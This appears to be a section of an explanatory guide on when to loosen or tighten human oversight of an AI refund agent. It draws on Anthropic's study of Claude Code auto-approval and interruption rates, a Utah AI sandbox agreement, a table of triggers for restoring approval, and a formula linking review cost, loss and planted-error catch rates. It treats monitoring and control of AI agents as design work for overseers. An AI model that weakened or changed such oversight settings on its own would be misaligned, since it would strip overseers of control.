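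A system's record no longer applies once its model is replaced. Zhu and Cai treat the model, the software around it, its environment and whoever delegates the work as one configured system, so the old model's 500 clean refunds are evidence only about the old system. The new system may well be better, but if the shop tests it only on its 100 old claims, even a perfect result leaves an upper limit of 3% on the error rate.

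Zhu and Cai also think a low error rate isn't enough to justify giving an agent more freedom. They would widen what an agent may do only where there is evidence that its authority has limits, that people can detect its failures and recover from them safely, and that human control fits the situation. They call this justified delegation and offer it as a rule of thumb, not a certifiable score.

### What users do without a formal plan

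Many people loosen oversight gradually without setting any targets. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins work and ends when it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts.

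Anthropic thinks users oversee agents differently as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when it needs redirecting. Claude also stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic concludes that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but other researchers have measured low catch rates, which also count against requiring approval for every action.

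The same figures are also consistent with weaker oversight. Experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and under automatic approval an action has already run by the time anyone objects to it. Their most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have stopped harmful actions, but Anthropic doesn't list preventing harm as a separate category among the common reasons.

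Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work, as Anthropic acknowledges. They aren't typical users either, because the study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time it was published had averaged about five a day. These people may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from users finding the setting they preferred.

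Deciding between the two interpretations would require comparing how many harmful actions get through under each style of oversight on similar tasks. The study measured what users did but did not measure how many harmful actions they missed.

Anthropic also analysed 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%), which Anthropic attributes partly to the difficulty of approving the many steps in a complex task.

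Claude made these judgements, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff couldn't inspect the underlying data. In the cases they could check, Claude sometimes judged that a person was involved when no one was, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. But customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests. The data come from one company's models, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

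Even 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 apparently irreversible actions in the sample. The share would be much higher at the refund shop, where the agent mostly pays people and writes to them. A programmer who interrupts a coding agent can often restore the files, but an employee who interrupts the refund agent can't recall the $64 it has just sent. Moving from approval to watching therefore suits the agent's draft replies better than its payments.

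### What should bring closer oversight back

The shop should decide in advance what will make it tighten oversight, because after months without trouble it will be tempting to explain a warning away.

| What happens | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | The supplier retires the current model | Run the new one in shadow on current claims, then approve every case for a while |
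| A new tool or source of data | The agent can now issue store credit | Approve every use of it, and leave the other permissions alone |
| An incident or near miss | The agent pays the wrong Ana Ruiz | Pause that kind of payment and search earlier cases for the same mistake |
| A falling catch rate | Employees stop 8 of 20 planted errors, after stopping 12 of the previous 20 | Shorten their review shifts, lower the daily cap and test again |
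| Overloaded reviewers | Fifty requests arrive a day and employees have time for forty | Have the agent take on fewer claims |

More approval prompts would make the last two problems worse, so the shop has to give the agent less to do or find more people. The fall in catch rates shown in the table could also be due to chance, so the manager should test again and not take it as proof that anyone has become careless.

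An organization can tighten oversight only where the agent has made mistakes. If the agent confuses two customers with the same name, employees can start approving payments to customers who share a name, while other payments continue as before. After a change of model, though, nobody knows which of the agent's permissions its earlier record still justifies, so all of them need checking.

### Who decides

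In Utah, the company can't give its system more freedom by itself. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says that any change to the proposal, which includes the safety protocol, must be in writing and signed by all parties. The agreement lasts twelve months unless the parties extend it, and the company remains fully responsible for monitoring throughout. The state can tighten oversight more quickly. The department's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox* says that officials audit running pilots, can remove a company immediately if it breaks the law or the agreement, and can end an agreement at any time.

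One weakness is that Nolla's chief medical adviser is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, and those physicians' decisions help determine whether the company meets its targets. The agreement partly addresses this by letting outside auditors, vetted by the state, use anonymised data to validate the results. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asks whether the system counts as a medical device that needs federal review.

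The shop can likewise make oversight faster to tighten than to loosen. Any employee may stop the agent or require approval again for a type of payment, without asking first and even if the concern turns out to be mistaken. Only the manager may loosen a limit, and only after the accountant has checked the evidence. The developer changes the setting but doesn't decide what it should be, and the agent can't change it.

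### Raising the $100 limit

Suppose the manager wants to let the agent pay refunds of up to $150 without approval. The agent's record on small refunds is weak evidence, since larger claims may be more complicated or attract more fraud. But employees already decide whether to approve each refund between $100 and $150, so she can use those decisions as evidence instead.

As shown earlier, a review pays for itself when *p* × *L* × *d* is more than its cost *c*, where *L* is the loss from a harmful action. If employees have found nothing wrong in *n* cases, *p* is at most about 3/(*n* × *d*), so a review saves at most about 3*L*/*n*. The shop can therefore drop the review once *n* reaches 3*L*/*c*. For a $150 refund and a $0.50 review, that is 900 cases, or six months at five such claims a day.

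The catch rate cancels out of this formula, but the shop still needs to know it. Employees who never read the prompts would also find nothing wrong in 900 cases. The shop could correctly conclude from the formula that their reviews were worthless, but the agent might still be making expensive mistakes. With a catch rate of 60%, the 900 cases put the error rate below about 0.6% and the expected loss at no more than $0.83 per $150 refund. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the error rate could be almost 2.5% and the expected loss $3.68, so the shop should improve the review before considering removing it.

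If the manager goes ahead, she should record the decision so that somebody else could later judge or reverse it:

From 1 June, employees will review refunds above $100 and up to $150 the morning after they are paid, instead of approving them first. The change applies only to the current model, tools and returns policy. Refusals still need approval, and the $2,000 daily cap stays. Employees found nothing wrong in 900 requests since December, and in a test they stopped 24 of 40 planted errors. Up to about 0.6% of these refunds could still be wrong, or more if employees catch fewer errors than the test suggests. The manager made the decision, and the accountant checked the figures. Refunds in this range will need approval before payment again if the model, tools or policy change, a wrong payment above $100 goes out, or a morning review is more than a day late. The change expires on 1 December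 unless the manager renews it.

If the supplier replaces the model in July, the limit goes back to $100 that day, even if every refund since June has been correct. The accountant keeps the old figures but starts a new count.
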